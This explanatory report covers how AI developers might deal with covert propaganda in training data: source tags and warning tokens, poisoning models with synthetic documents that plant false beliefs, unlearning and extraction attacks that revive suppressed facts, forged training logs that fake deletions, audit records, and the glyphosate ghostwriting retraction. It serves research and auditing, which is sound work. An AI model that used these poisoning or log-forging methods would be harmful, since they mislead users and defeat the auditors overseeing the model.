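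This helps explain why Gao and colleagues saw a benefit, since their main tests used long prompts, with five worked examples before each question. An exposed campaign might matter most when someone asks a chatbot a single short question, as many people do. But the artificial languages exaggerate the problem, because the tags described every kind of sentence the model saw, while a developer who tagged one campaign would leave most of the corpus unchanged.

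### A special token for harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a tag with a fixed meaning. Classifiers first scored web text for harmfulness. The researchers then inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in each harmful segment. They inserted 5% as many of these tokens as the segment had tokens, so a 1,000-token segment would contain about 50. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

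The researchers also use the warning token when the model generates text. Their method, Safe Beam Search, keeps several possible continuations and extends each by one token at a time. At every step it checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token next, discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by it, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the probability of the warning token after each is 30%, 2%, 25% and 1%, respectively. The method drops the first and third, even though the first was the most likely text. It always drops half, so if every candidate is harmful, it can only keep the less harmful ones.

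The next table shows how often models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests. All were first trained to follow instructions, with examples of refusing harmful requests, and then trained further on math problems, which tends to weaken safety training. In the third to fifth rows, each model's training data included all the data used in the row above.

| Pretraining | Harmful requests answered |
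|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| Warning token added during pretraining | about 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, warning token only in instruction training | about 30% |

The token by itself accounts for at most the drop from 20.0% to about 8%, because the search method may have caused part of that drop. Before any instruction training, an ordinary model complied with 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model with 11%. Safety pretraining lowered the rate considerably both with and without the search.

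The last row suggests that a token helps much less when it is introduced late. But that model had ordinary pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten texts, refusals and moral education. Their absence may explain part of the gap between 8% and 30%.

Training only on the safest text made the model comply with harmful requests more often, perhaps because it had never seen harmful material and hadn't learned how to respond to it. This counts against exclusion, but a question about the war in Ukraine is not a harmful request, and the test did not measure whether the models accepted false claims.

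A similar token for propaganda would have two problems. The model could learn to predict the token from a campaign's usual phrases, but it would have few cues when planted text reads like ordinary journalism. A search that avoids the token might also reject text that quotes a false claim to correct it.

### Learning which source to believe

The closest evidence on belief comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024; first version 2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They tested whether a model more readily accepts new statements carrying a tag that was reliable in the past. They used Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion weights, and facts about 4,000 famous people.

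The researchers gave each person a meaningless alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. In the first stage of extra training, the model saw definitions linking aliases to people, along with separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the other never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might link an alias to Socrates when the answers described someone else.

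The second stage trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, half under each tag. All the definitions were correct, but no questions and answers confirmed this. The researchers then asked about the new aliases. If the model had accepted that "qwe" meant Marie Curie, for example, it should answer that qwe was a scientist.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases defined under the reliable tag. Because the tags were random strings, the difference must have come from the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect small but significant, and it held over 20 repetitions. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. They also found the effect in other language models and, in an adapted form, in an image classifier. Among the Pythia models, it became noticeable at about 1 billion weights and grew with model size.

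The effect depended on how consistent the tags had been, and it disappeared when each tag was right half the time. On direct questions, it appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition, so a tag at the very end had no effect. If this also holds for ordinary documents, a developer should put the source tag before the claim.

A tag the model had not seen before did not make it cautious. When the researchers introduced a third random tag in the second stage, the model answered direct questions about definitions under that tag better than questions about definitions under the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages. The result suggests that putting a new tag on exposed documents won't make a model believe them less just because the tag is unfamiliar. The model also needs evidence that text under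 the tag tends to be wrong.

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar test with GPT-3. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of them, the training text also included an unsourced description that matched one outlet's. When these descriptions matched TechNews for all 40, the model repeated TechNews's version for 98% of the other 20. When they matched TechNews 75% of the time, it did so for 92%, and when they matched each outlet equally often, it did so for 60%.

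These effects are much larger, but the model had been trained on both versions and only had to repeat one. Early tests in which it also had to act on the reliable description were inconclusive. If a covert campaign targets a little-known subject, the training data may contain no competing version.

The results were less encouraging with more realistic documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated a false claim as true, for example, that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model accepted the claim about equally often whether the texts cited well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none.

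The two findings are compatible. In the experiments with aliases and chatbots, the source's track record predicted which statements were right, and the model saw that record repeatedly. In Slocum and colleagues' texts, the names were incidental details. A covert influence document that names its real sponsor once, in a footnote, is probably closer to the second case.

### How tagged claims leak into untagged answers

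In the earlier example with 100 documents, tagging worked as well as exclusion because the ideal learner kept tagged and untagged text completely separate. Real models store both in the same weights. Training on a tagged article about cakes changes weights that the model also uses when someone asks about cakes without the tag. Unless training on untagged text reverses those changes, some of the article's claim will carry over into the model's untagged answers.

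Slocum and colleagues' main experiments show how strong this leakage can be. They put the same tag in front of every false document because earlier versions of the model kept bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations. As in MeCo, they did not train the model to predict the tag. They also mixed in an equal number of ordinary, untagged web pages.

The tag made the model mention the claim less often, but it hardly weakened the belief. When asked about the subject without the tag, the model usually still answered as if the claim were true. It used the false temperature when writing code for an oven, and it often defended such claims when another model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic science were easier to dislodge. A developer who only counted how often a model trained with tags mentioned a campaign's story could therefore wrongly conclude that the tag had contained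 the story's influence.

Nothing in the training text linked the tag to falsehood, so this experiment did not test a warning. The model also saw 40,000 documents supporting one claim late in training, and the ordinary web pages were not chosen to contradict it. A real campaign would usually face more competition from other text. But even when a tag has a bad record, the text under it still has some influence. In the first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, definitions under the unreliable tag made answers slightly worse than having no definitions.

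The 100-document example can include leakage. Let λ be the fraction of a tagged document's normal influence that remains when a user asks without the tag. With 70 ordinary documents, 7 of which assert claim B, and 30 tagged documents that all assert it, the share of answers that assert B is:

(7 + 30λ) / (70 + 30λ)

If λ is 0, the result is 10%, the same as for exclusion. If λ is 0.2, it is 17%, the same as when the developer gives each planted document one-fifth weight. If λ is 0.5, it is 26%, and if λ is 1, the tag has no effect and the result is 37%. For questions without the tag, a leaky tag therefore has the same effect as down-weighting the planted documents by an amount the developer hasn't chosen and may not know.

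MeCo is designed to let a model use what it learned from documents labeled with web addresses even when the prompt has no address. Even a model that saw addresses on every document, with no cooldown, correctly answered 72.4% of one set of easier science questions when prompted without them, compared with 75.1% for standard training. Because knowledge carries over this way, labeling propaganda with its web address would be a poor way to contain its influence.

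### Missing and forged tags

If a tag goes missing before training, the model trains on the document as ordinary text. This could happen when another developer downloads a tagged corpus and removes anything that doesn't look like prose, or when an untagged copy of the document survives on another site. A copy in MeCo's cooldown phase could be especially harmful, because that phase comes at the end of training and uses only untagged documents.

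A hidden sponsor could imitate a tag that marks a source as trustworthy. MeCo's address line is plain text, so a planted page could begin with Wikipedia's address. A developer can prevent this by using a special token for the tag and removing any text that imitates it from web pages.

Stopping a sponsor from earning a good tag is harder. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the reliable tag correct 95% of the time, the model accepted false definitions with that tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. A site like that of the "International Burke Institute", which mostly copied articles from elsewhere, could build a good record and then spread a few false claims under it.

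Users can forge tags as well. Gao and colleagues' invented addresses worked because the model responded to an address even if the site didn't exist. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, went further and trained a model to treat anything in a "facts" tag as true, using documents about thousands of false claims, each with its claim in the tag. They then put new false claims in the tag and asked the model simple questions about them. The share of answers that acted on the claim without mentioning the tag rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

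The researchers wanted this effect because it lets them test how a model behaves in invented situations. In a public product, anyone who could insert such a tag could change the model's answers. A developer who trains with tags for trusted or verified sources should prevent users and retrieved web pages from supplying them.

### Why a label added after exposure does nothing by itself

A source tag affects a model only during training, so tagging the corpus afterward does not change the existing model.

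A model also does not necessarily remember which tag came with a statement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity during a question, which tag had marked the alias's definition. The classifier failed in their standard setup, where the tag came first. The tag had affected how much the model learned from the definition, but they found no sign that the model retrieved the tag when answering. Changing the label in the developer's records later cannot undo the tag's effect on what the model learned.

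The developer has to train again to use the new label. Training from scratch on the tagged corpus takes as much compute as retraining without the documents. Training the existing model further on the tagged copies takes less, but it repeats the campaign's claims, and leakage could strengthen them. Korbak and colleagues' tags also worked less well when they were introduced late in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment did not test this option, because the definitions in its second stage were all new to the model.

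A label can take effect at once in retrieval, where the model reads it with the document before answering. A developer can also put it in the instructions the model gets before each conversation, though this may not be enough to counter something the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues told their models that recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles, which reduced belief in the false claims only slightly. However, the instruction did not name the claim, and a developer who knows about a campaign could name it.

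### Warnings in plain words

A plain-language warning seems better suited to exposed documents than an address or a random string, because the model already partly knows what the words mean. The developer could write, for example, "A government secretly paid for this article, and its account of the arrests is false." But even if the model can explain that warning, it may not learn any less from the text that follows.

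Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", and skipped the first stage. On direct questions about the link between alias and person, the model did better when the statement had used "is". On questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where they had lived, "is" gave no such advantage. The wording therefore affected what the model said about the claim itself more than what it inferred from the claim. The statements were single lines about aliases, which are very different from a news article under a warning.

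Models also handle written warnings in the prompt poorly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions with another predictor's choice and a statement of how often that predictor was right. For a four-option question with the predictor's errors spread evenly over the wrong options, a reader following Bayes' rule should multiply the odds of the suggested option by 3r / (1 − r), where r is the predictor's reliability.

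At 25% reliability this equals 1, so the suggestion should make no difference. At 5% the odds should fall to about 16% of what they were, and at 0% the reader should rule the option out. Instead, both models moved substantially toward the suggested option at 25% and even at 0%. They also moved further toward it when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%. Reading a warning in a prompt is different from training on one, so we can't use this result to predict what a warning in the corpus would do. But it is a reason not to assume that a model will apply one sensibly.

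None of these experiments shows that a sentence at the top of a planted article keeps a model from believing the article after pretraining. They also don't show whether one warning is enough for a long text or whether each false claim needs a warning beside it. A warning that a text was planted may need to work differently from a warning that it is false, because covert influence documents can be accurate. A model that learned to reject everything in the state-scripted articles about COVID-19 would reject the true case counts along with the propaganda.

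A convincing test would train three otherwise identical models on the same campaign, one with no label, one with a neutral tag and one with a written warning, and compare them with a fourth model trained without the campaign. The test questions should leave out the tag and, as in Tian and Rizoiu's tests, include decisions that depend on the campaign's claim.

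## Checking from outside what was done to a document

If a developer says it has labeled or deleted an exposed document, an outsider who can only question the model can confirm very little. An auditor with access to the weights can run better tests, but the strongest evidence comes from the corpus and the records of the training run.

### Retraining a model to see what it kept

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning erases information or only makes it harder to reach. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn the years of several hundred historical events, then retrained it on the correct years for four fifths of the events and asked about the rest. The retrained years give no clue to the others, so a model that had lost them all would have to guess. Correct answers would mean that the remaining years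 were still in the weights, and that unlearning had suppressed all the years in a similar way, so retraining on some made the others accessible again.

The researchers tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining. On the held-back questions, the treated models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. As a check, the researchers retrained a model on invented birthdays it had never seen. Its accuracy on other invented birthdays rose no higher than 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

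By contrast, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35% when the model had learned the invented birthdays in a short extra training run before unlearning them. RESTOR's falsehoods also came late in training, so its good results may not carry over to documents a model learned in pretraining.

Successful recovery proves that information remained, but a failed attempt is inconclusive because a model might suppress each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some would not release the others. The test also needs facts that don't imply one another. The claims in an influence campaign often support a single story, so retraining on half of them could teach the model the other half. An auditor would have to use unrelated details, such as invented names and figures from different articles.

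Stress tests from 2026 showed similar weaknesses in newer methods. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model unlearn facts about fictional authors. Several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting. But when another model wrote prompts to extract the facts, the treated models leaked information in 72.8 to 84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for the untreated model. An automated judge counted the leaks, and a human check agreed with it on only seven of ten answers.

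In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested five unlearning methods on hazardous technical knowledge. One method lowered a model's accuracy on direct questions from 69% to 26%, but the most effective extraction technique brought it back to 60%. The method that best resisted extraction on that model held accuracy under extraction to 28%, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless questions about closely related subjects from 100% to 26%. A developer who used such a method to remove a false story about a war might also remove much of what the model knows about the war.

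Extraction attacks matter less for propaganda than for dangerous instructions, because few people would work hard to make a chatbot repeat a false story. But suppressed content can also return by accident. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that harmless extra training brought back unlearned names if its sentences had the same structure as the unlearned text. Training on other facts about the same people had a much weaker effect. A customer who trains a model further to write news reports might therefore revive a planted news story that the model had unlearned. Paraphrasing the text into varied sentence forms before unlearning it reduced the effect.

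### Why weights can't prove a deletion

Even a perfect test of what a model knows would not show which documents it was trained on. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that training can reach the same weights with or without a given document.

Their argument starts from how training programs process documents in small batches: the program computes how each document in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average. Suppose a planted article would raise one weight by 3 and an honest article in the same batch would lower it by 1. The average change is +1. Two other honest articles that would change the weight by 0 and +2 give the same average, so no one can tell from the resulting weight which pair the program used. In a real model, the averages would have to match, at least approximately, for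 all the weights at once.

A dishonest developer could fake a deletion by altering its training log. Suppose the log contains the weights saved after each step and the documents used in between. An auditor can rerun a step and compare the result with the saved weights, allowing a small difference because chips round numbers differently. For each batch that contained the planted article, the developer substitutes, in the log only, a batch that produces almost the same step. The model hasn't changed, but the log now seems to describe a run without the article.

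Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the whole series of saved weights can prove unlearning. An auditor has to verify the process that produced them. This also applies to retraining from scratch, since a developer could submit a forged log instead of retraining.

Forging a log is harder in practice than the argument may suggest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that replacing whole batches left errors several orders of magnitude larger than the normal differences between reruns. Errors from replacing a single example were sometimes close to the normal range and sometimes far outside it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defenses against two known ways of forging.

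A developer can easily forge the log where text has been copied. If a corpus holds both a scholar's article and the copy on the "International Burke Institute" website, the developer can swap one for the other in the log without any error, though the swap would matter little.

A developer can also make a model's answers look right. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that most checks after unlearning rely on outputs, and presents two attacks that deceive them. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes changing the unlearned model so that an auditor who compares it with the original can clearly tell the forget set from other text. A second component hides this signal from ordinary users. The signal would show that the developer had applied unlearning to those documents, but not that their influence on other answers was gone.

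### Fingerprints and training records

A developer can give much better evidence by recording what it does during training. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a document as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore commit to a corpus without publishing the texts by signing and dating a list of their fingerprints before training.

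A signed list shows only what the developer declared. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, devised a way to tie the list to the training run. The developer combines all the fingerprints, adds a random number of its own, and computes one more hash:

seed = H(H(document 1), H(document 2), …, H(document n), random number)

The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Removing even one document from the list later changes the seed and the entire order, so the developer can't secretly edit the list to fit a run that has already taken place.

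The auditor then checks whether the model trained in that order. Language models briefly become better at predicting text they have just seen, so each saved version of the model should be unusually good at predicting the documents scheduled just before it was saved. Testing 1% of the documents takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. If part of the run looks suspicious, the auditor can repeat that part and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones.

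In experiments with GPT-2, this method detected fabricated checkpoints and showed when a developer had skipped some of the declared documents. It is much weaker against a developer who secretly trains on additional documents, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues say that it can't detect small additions, so it can't expose a developer who falsely claims to have excluded a few planted articles.

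Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address this gap by recording every update in a signed log. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. The entries are chained, so nobody can alter one later without breaking the chain. The system also reruns a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected nearly all attacks of the size that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model.

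The practical version depends on a protected program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with it. This version also gives full protection only when the auditor can see the training data.

Other proposals try to keep the data confidential. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer at first hands over only hashes of its training record, and the checks run on a computer cluster that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting a developer prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit. The developer commits to its dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them. But proving how a model was trained takes far more work than proving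 that it produced a single answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small add-on to a fixed model as the natural place to start, which would suit a record of unlearning better than a record of pretraining.

### How an auditor would check one article

Suppose a corpus contains three ordinary documents with the fingerprints 12, 35 and 58. (Real fingerprints have dozens of characters.) Investigators have exposed a planted article. Its plain text has the fingerprint 47, and the same text with a source tag at the top has the fingerprint 83.

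If the developer says it excluded the article, its signed list should read 12, 35, 58. If it says it kept the article with a label, the list should read 12, 35, 58, 83. The auditor takes an archive copy of the article, computes the fingerprints of the unlabeled version (47) and the labeled version (83), and looks for them on the list. Finding 83 but not 47 confirms that the list includes only the labeled version of the article. The developer has to compute the fingerprints from the text exactly as the model receives it, since a cleaning program might otherwise strip out the label after the list is signed.

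The auditor next computes the seed from the list and works out when the model should have seen each document. If document 83 belonged to the third part of the run, the version of the model saved after that part should predict the document better than the version saved before. One document gives a noisy result, so a real auditor would test many.

The developer might also have trained on document 47 without declaring it. Random checks are much more likely to detect undeclared training if the developer hid many articles than if it hid only one. Suppose the auditor reruns each update with a probability of 1%, and that a rerun always exposes undeclared text. If the developer hid one article in one update, the chance of catching it is 1%. If it hid 30 articles in 30 different updates, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. For 250 articles in 250 different updates, it is about 92%.

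Fingerprints also miss near-copies. If another website published the article with a new headline, its fingerprint might be 21, and the auditor would have no reason to look for that number. Finding such copies requires searching the text itself. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of the open training data of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They looked for passages of at least 40 words that matched their candidate documents, and removed 156 candidates that overlapped. This search could still miss paraphrases and shorter passages.

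The auditor needs the exact text of the exposed article to compute a fingerprint. If every library and web archive had deleted the article, nobody outside the company could check whether the developer had excluded it from the training data.

### Testing the model for traces of a document

Without training records, an auditor can try a membership test, which uses a model's predictions to estimate whether the model trained on a given text. Most of these tests check whether the model predicts the text unusually well. But a model can also predict a text well because the text is simple or resembles documents the model did train on.

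Banaei and colleagues measured how much evidence a single document leaves. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with the chosen documents inserted. They then compared the result with the official model, which had trained on the same data without the insertions, a better comparison than any real auditor would have.

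When a document was inserted once, the model's predictions improved more for it than for its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The average effect was clear but too small and variable to identify individual documents. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the documents that weren't inserted, the main test caught only 3.8% of those that were, and an improved version caught 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised these figures to 16.5% and 31.4%, largely because short forum posts were easier to detect. Tests that didn't use a comparison model caught at most 1.6%.

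A positive result can be weak evidence that a model trained on a document. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, of which the model trained on 20. A test that detects 3.8% of the training documents and wrongly flags about 1% of the rest would correctly flag about one document and wrongly flag about 100. A negative result is even weaker evidence that a document was excluded, because the test misses most of the documents the model trained on.

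Whole collections are easier to test. With 13 matched pairs and the ideal comparison model, the researchers could detect training on a collection 80% of the time. Repetition also makes detection easier. The test caught 79% of documents that the model had been trained on eight times, again with about 1% false alarms. This makes the test more promising for a campaign like the Pravda network, which publishes the same stories on many sites.

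An auditor would need, for comparison, similar articles that the model had definitely not trained on. Training on scientific papers made the model better at predicting similar papers that nobody had inserted, and this effect was larger than that of inserting a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 papers the model had never seen with unrelated forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, a model that had trained on TASS reports might seem to have trained on the Pravda network's rewrites of them.

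*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) shows how a developer could prove cryptographically that it had correctly run a membership test on a secret model. The test it uses, Min-K%, is one of those that performed close to chance in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. An auditor could therefore be certain that the developer ran the test correctly and still not know whether the model had trained on the document.

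### What regulators have accepted as proof

Regulators have so far relied on simpler evidence. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos and videos.

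The order required the deletion of models "developed in whole or in part" with the biometric data, according to Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), two lawyers who analyzed it. They believed it was the first FTC settlement to require such deletion, although in 2019 the agency had ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. According to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement an "important course correction" because the agency had let Google and Facebook keep their algorithms in earlier cases against them.

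The proof of deletion was Everalbum's own written statement, which it had to swear under penalty of perjury. The company also had to file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC said it would make public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

The FTC has used the same remedy since. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in a settlement to delete face recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

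Destroying a whole model avoids the question of what unlearning has left in the weights, but an outsider still can't confirm that no copy remains. It would also be an extreme response to a few planted articles among billions of documents. These cases concerned personal data that companies had obtained or used improperly, and a developer who unknowingly collected propaganda from the public web would be in a different legal position. The cases suggest the more modest measure of requiring a developer to swear that its list of excluded documents is accurate.

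### What developers must disclose in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, the types of private data, web scraping, user data and synthetic data. A company must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped itself, ranked by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

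These summaries can show that a company used a large propaganda site, but they can't prove that it excluded one. A site missing from the list may be among the 90% of domains that the list doesn't cover. Its pages may also have reached the company through a public dataset such as Common Crawl, which the company can name without listing every site in it. Companies use the template to describe what they did to remove illegal content, but covert propaganda is often legal. They don't have to give document fingerprints, the weight given to each source or the labels attached to individual texts.

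An auditor would have to get those details from the developer. The table shows what the auditor could then establish from each kind of evidence.

| Response | In the corpus | In the training record | In the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | A search finds exact copies and long matching passages, but may miss paraphrases | The document's fingerprint is not on the signed list; random reruns may expose a large undeclared campaign, but probably not one article | Membership tests may detect a whole collection; a negative result for one document means little |
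| Machine unlearning | The forget set matches the list of exposed documents; the original corpus still contains them | The developer ran the stated algorithm on that forget set | Recovery tests can show that information remains, but can't prove that it is gone |
| Down-weighting | The stored weight for each document, if the developer keeps one | Rerunning an update shows whether the program applied that weight | Almost nothing, since a lower weight looks much like fewer copies |
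| Source tag | The tag is on every copy that a search finds | The fingerprint of the tagged text is on the list and that of the untagged text is not | An auditor who knows the tag can compare answers with and without it, but this doesn't show that every copy had one |

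## A ghostwritten safety review of glyphosate: retraction as a label

Retraction is the standard label academic journals put on papers they no longer stand behind. In November 2025 an editor retracted a 25-year-old review that had declared the weed killer Roundup safe. Court documents had shown eight years earlier that employees of Monsanto, which made Roundup, had secretly helped write the review.

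### What the court documents showed

The review appeared in April 2000 in Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology, under the names of Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. It covered Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, and concluded that under present and expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". The acknowledgments thanked Monsanto scientists for their help, but the review listed no Monsanto employee as an author.

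In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen. Thousands of people then sued Monsanto, saying that Roundup had given them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and the company had to hand over millions of pages of internal records. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) quotes an email that the Monsanto scientist William Heydens wrote shortly before the IARC decision. Heydens proposed that Monsanto staff write parts of a new paper and that outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The email, which became public in 2017, continued, "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000." *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, by U.S. Right to Know, describes a 2001 email in which a Monsanto scientist asked whether the team that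 had worked on the 2000 review could have Roundup polo shirts as a thank-you.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that this was ghostwriting. It says that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the authors disclosed it appropriately (Undark, 2026). The acknowledgments mentioned Monsanto's scientific support but not that its employees had drafted the text. That omission makes the review a covert influence document.

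### How the review spread

One Monsanto employee hoped the review would become "the" reference on glyphosate safety. In a 2025 study, Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, found that the review was among the top 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate. They summarize the study in *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Undark, 2025). The vast majority of papers that cite the review don't mention its questionable origins. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and New Zealand's health service cited it without caveats even after 2017.

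Some documents made the review look more trustworthy than it was. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service cited it when answering whether glyphosate causes cancer, and called such reviews by qualified experts the "most credible and reliable sources of information".

On Wikipedia, several editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting to articles on Roundup and similar weed killers, but more senior editors kept removing it. They defended the review by arguing that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it, so the absence of a retraction label counted in the paper's favor. Kaurov and Oreskes point out that Wikipedia is also part of the training data for many AI models.

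### The retraction and its grounds

Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review on July 25, 2025. Martin van den Berg, its co-editor-in-chief, said he had received no earlier complaints about the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The editors investigated for a month, and the retraction notice appeared on November 28. Van den Berg said the journal could have acted as early as 2017. Kaurov attributed the delay to the fact that "everyone thought that someone else would do it," according to AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*.

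*Better late than never* (Nestle, 2025) quotes the main points of the notice. The review's conclusions about cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies. The authors left out several other long-term studies that existed by 1999. Monsanto employees may have helped write the article without being credited as co-authors, and the authors may have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto. Van den Berg wrote that it was unclear how far Monsanto's contributions had influenced the conclusions, and that the editors had lost confidence in those conclusions.

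The notice therefore withdraws support for the review without establishing that glyphosate causes cancer. News coverage sometimes blurred this difference. *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026), from the Detroit radio station WDET, calls the review "fake" in its title, which goes further than the editor did.

### Can a ghostwritten paper be right?

In July 2026, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, by Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, called for the journal to reverse the retraction. The 66 signatories, most of them toxicologists, argue that van den Berg showed no fraud or scientific flaw. They say that Williams, Kroes and Munro left out studies because they had no access to proprietary data, a limit disclosed in the review, and that regulators and expert panels with access to all the data later reached similar conclusions.

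Several signatories have worked for chemical companies or consultancies. One, Helmut Greim, was the lead author of a 2015 glyphosate review that a Monsanto scientist claimed in an internal memo to have ghostwritten. These ties don't refute the argument, but the agreement of later assessments supports it less than it seems to, because some of them used the disputed review. Krimsky and Gillam note that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in 2016 when it found glyphosate "not likely" to cause cancer. The review probably mattered less in Europe. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that the two review papers under suspicion were among about 700 references it had considered on glyphosate's effects in mammals.

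The dispute is partly about the retraction guidance that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) gives journals. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) advise against retracting a paper solely because of an authorship dispute if there is no reason to doubt its findings. But they allow retraction if authors hid a major competing interest that, in the editor's view, would have unduly affected how editors and reviewers judged the work. A 2025 revision strengthened the case for retraction. It recommends retracting papers with "any form of misrepresentation", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

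Van den Berg had good reason to retract the review under either version. A review is useful because its authors select and weigh the evidence, so readers need to know whether the product's maker did some of that work. But individual statements in the review can still be accurate. Researchers disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer, according to PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026).

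### Why journals keep retracted papers readable

COPE describes retraction as a way to correct the literature and alert readers, not to punish authors. It tells journals to keep retracted papers online because other researchers may already have read and cited them. Someone checking a later paper can then see what the retracted one claimed and how much the later argument depends on it. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, likewise says retracted articles should stay public and carry a clear label.

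COPE allows a journal to remove an article's text only in "extremely limited cases", such as when the article is clearly defamatory, violates someone's privacy, is subject to a court order or might seriously endanger public health. Even then, the title and authors' names should stay online with an explanation of the removal. Van den Berg's stated grounds for the glyphosate retraction concern hidden authorship, payment and the choice of evidence, none of which is among COPE's examples.

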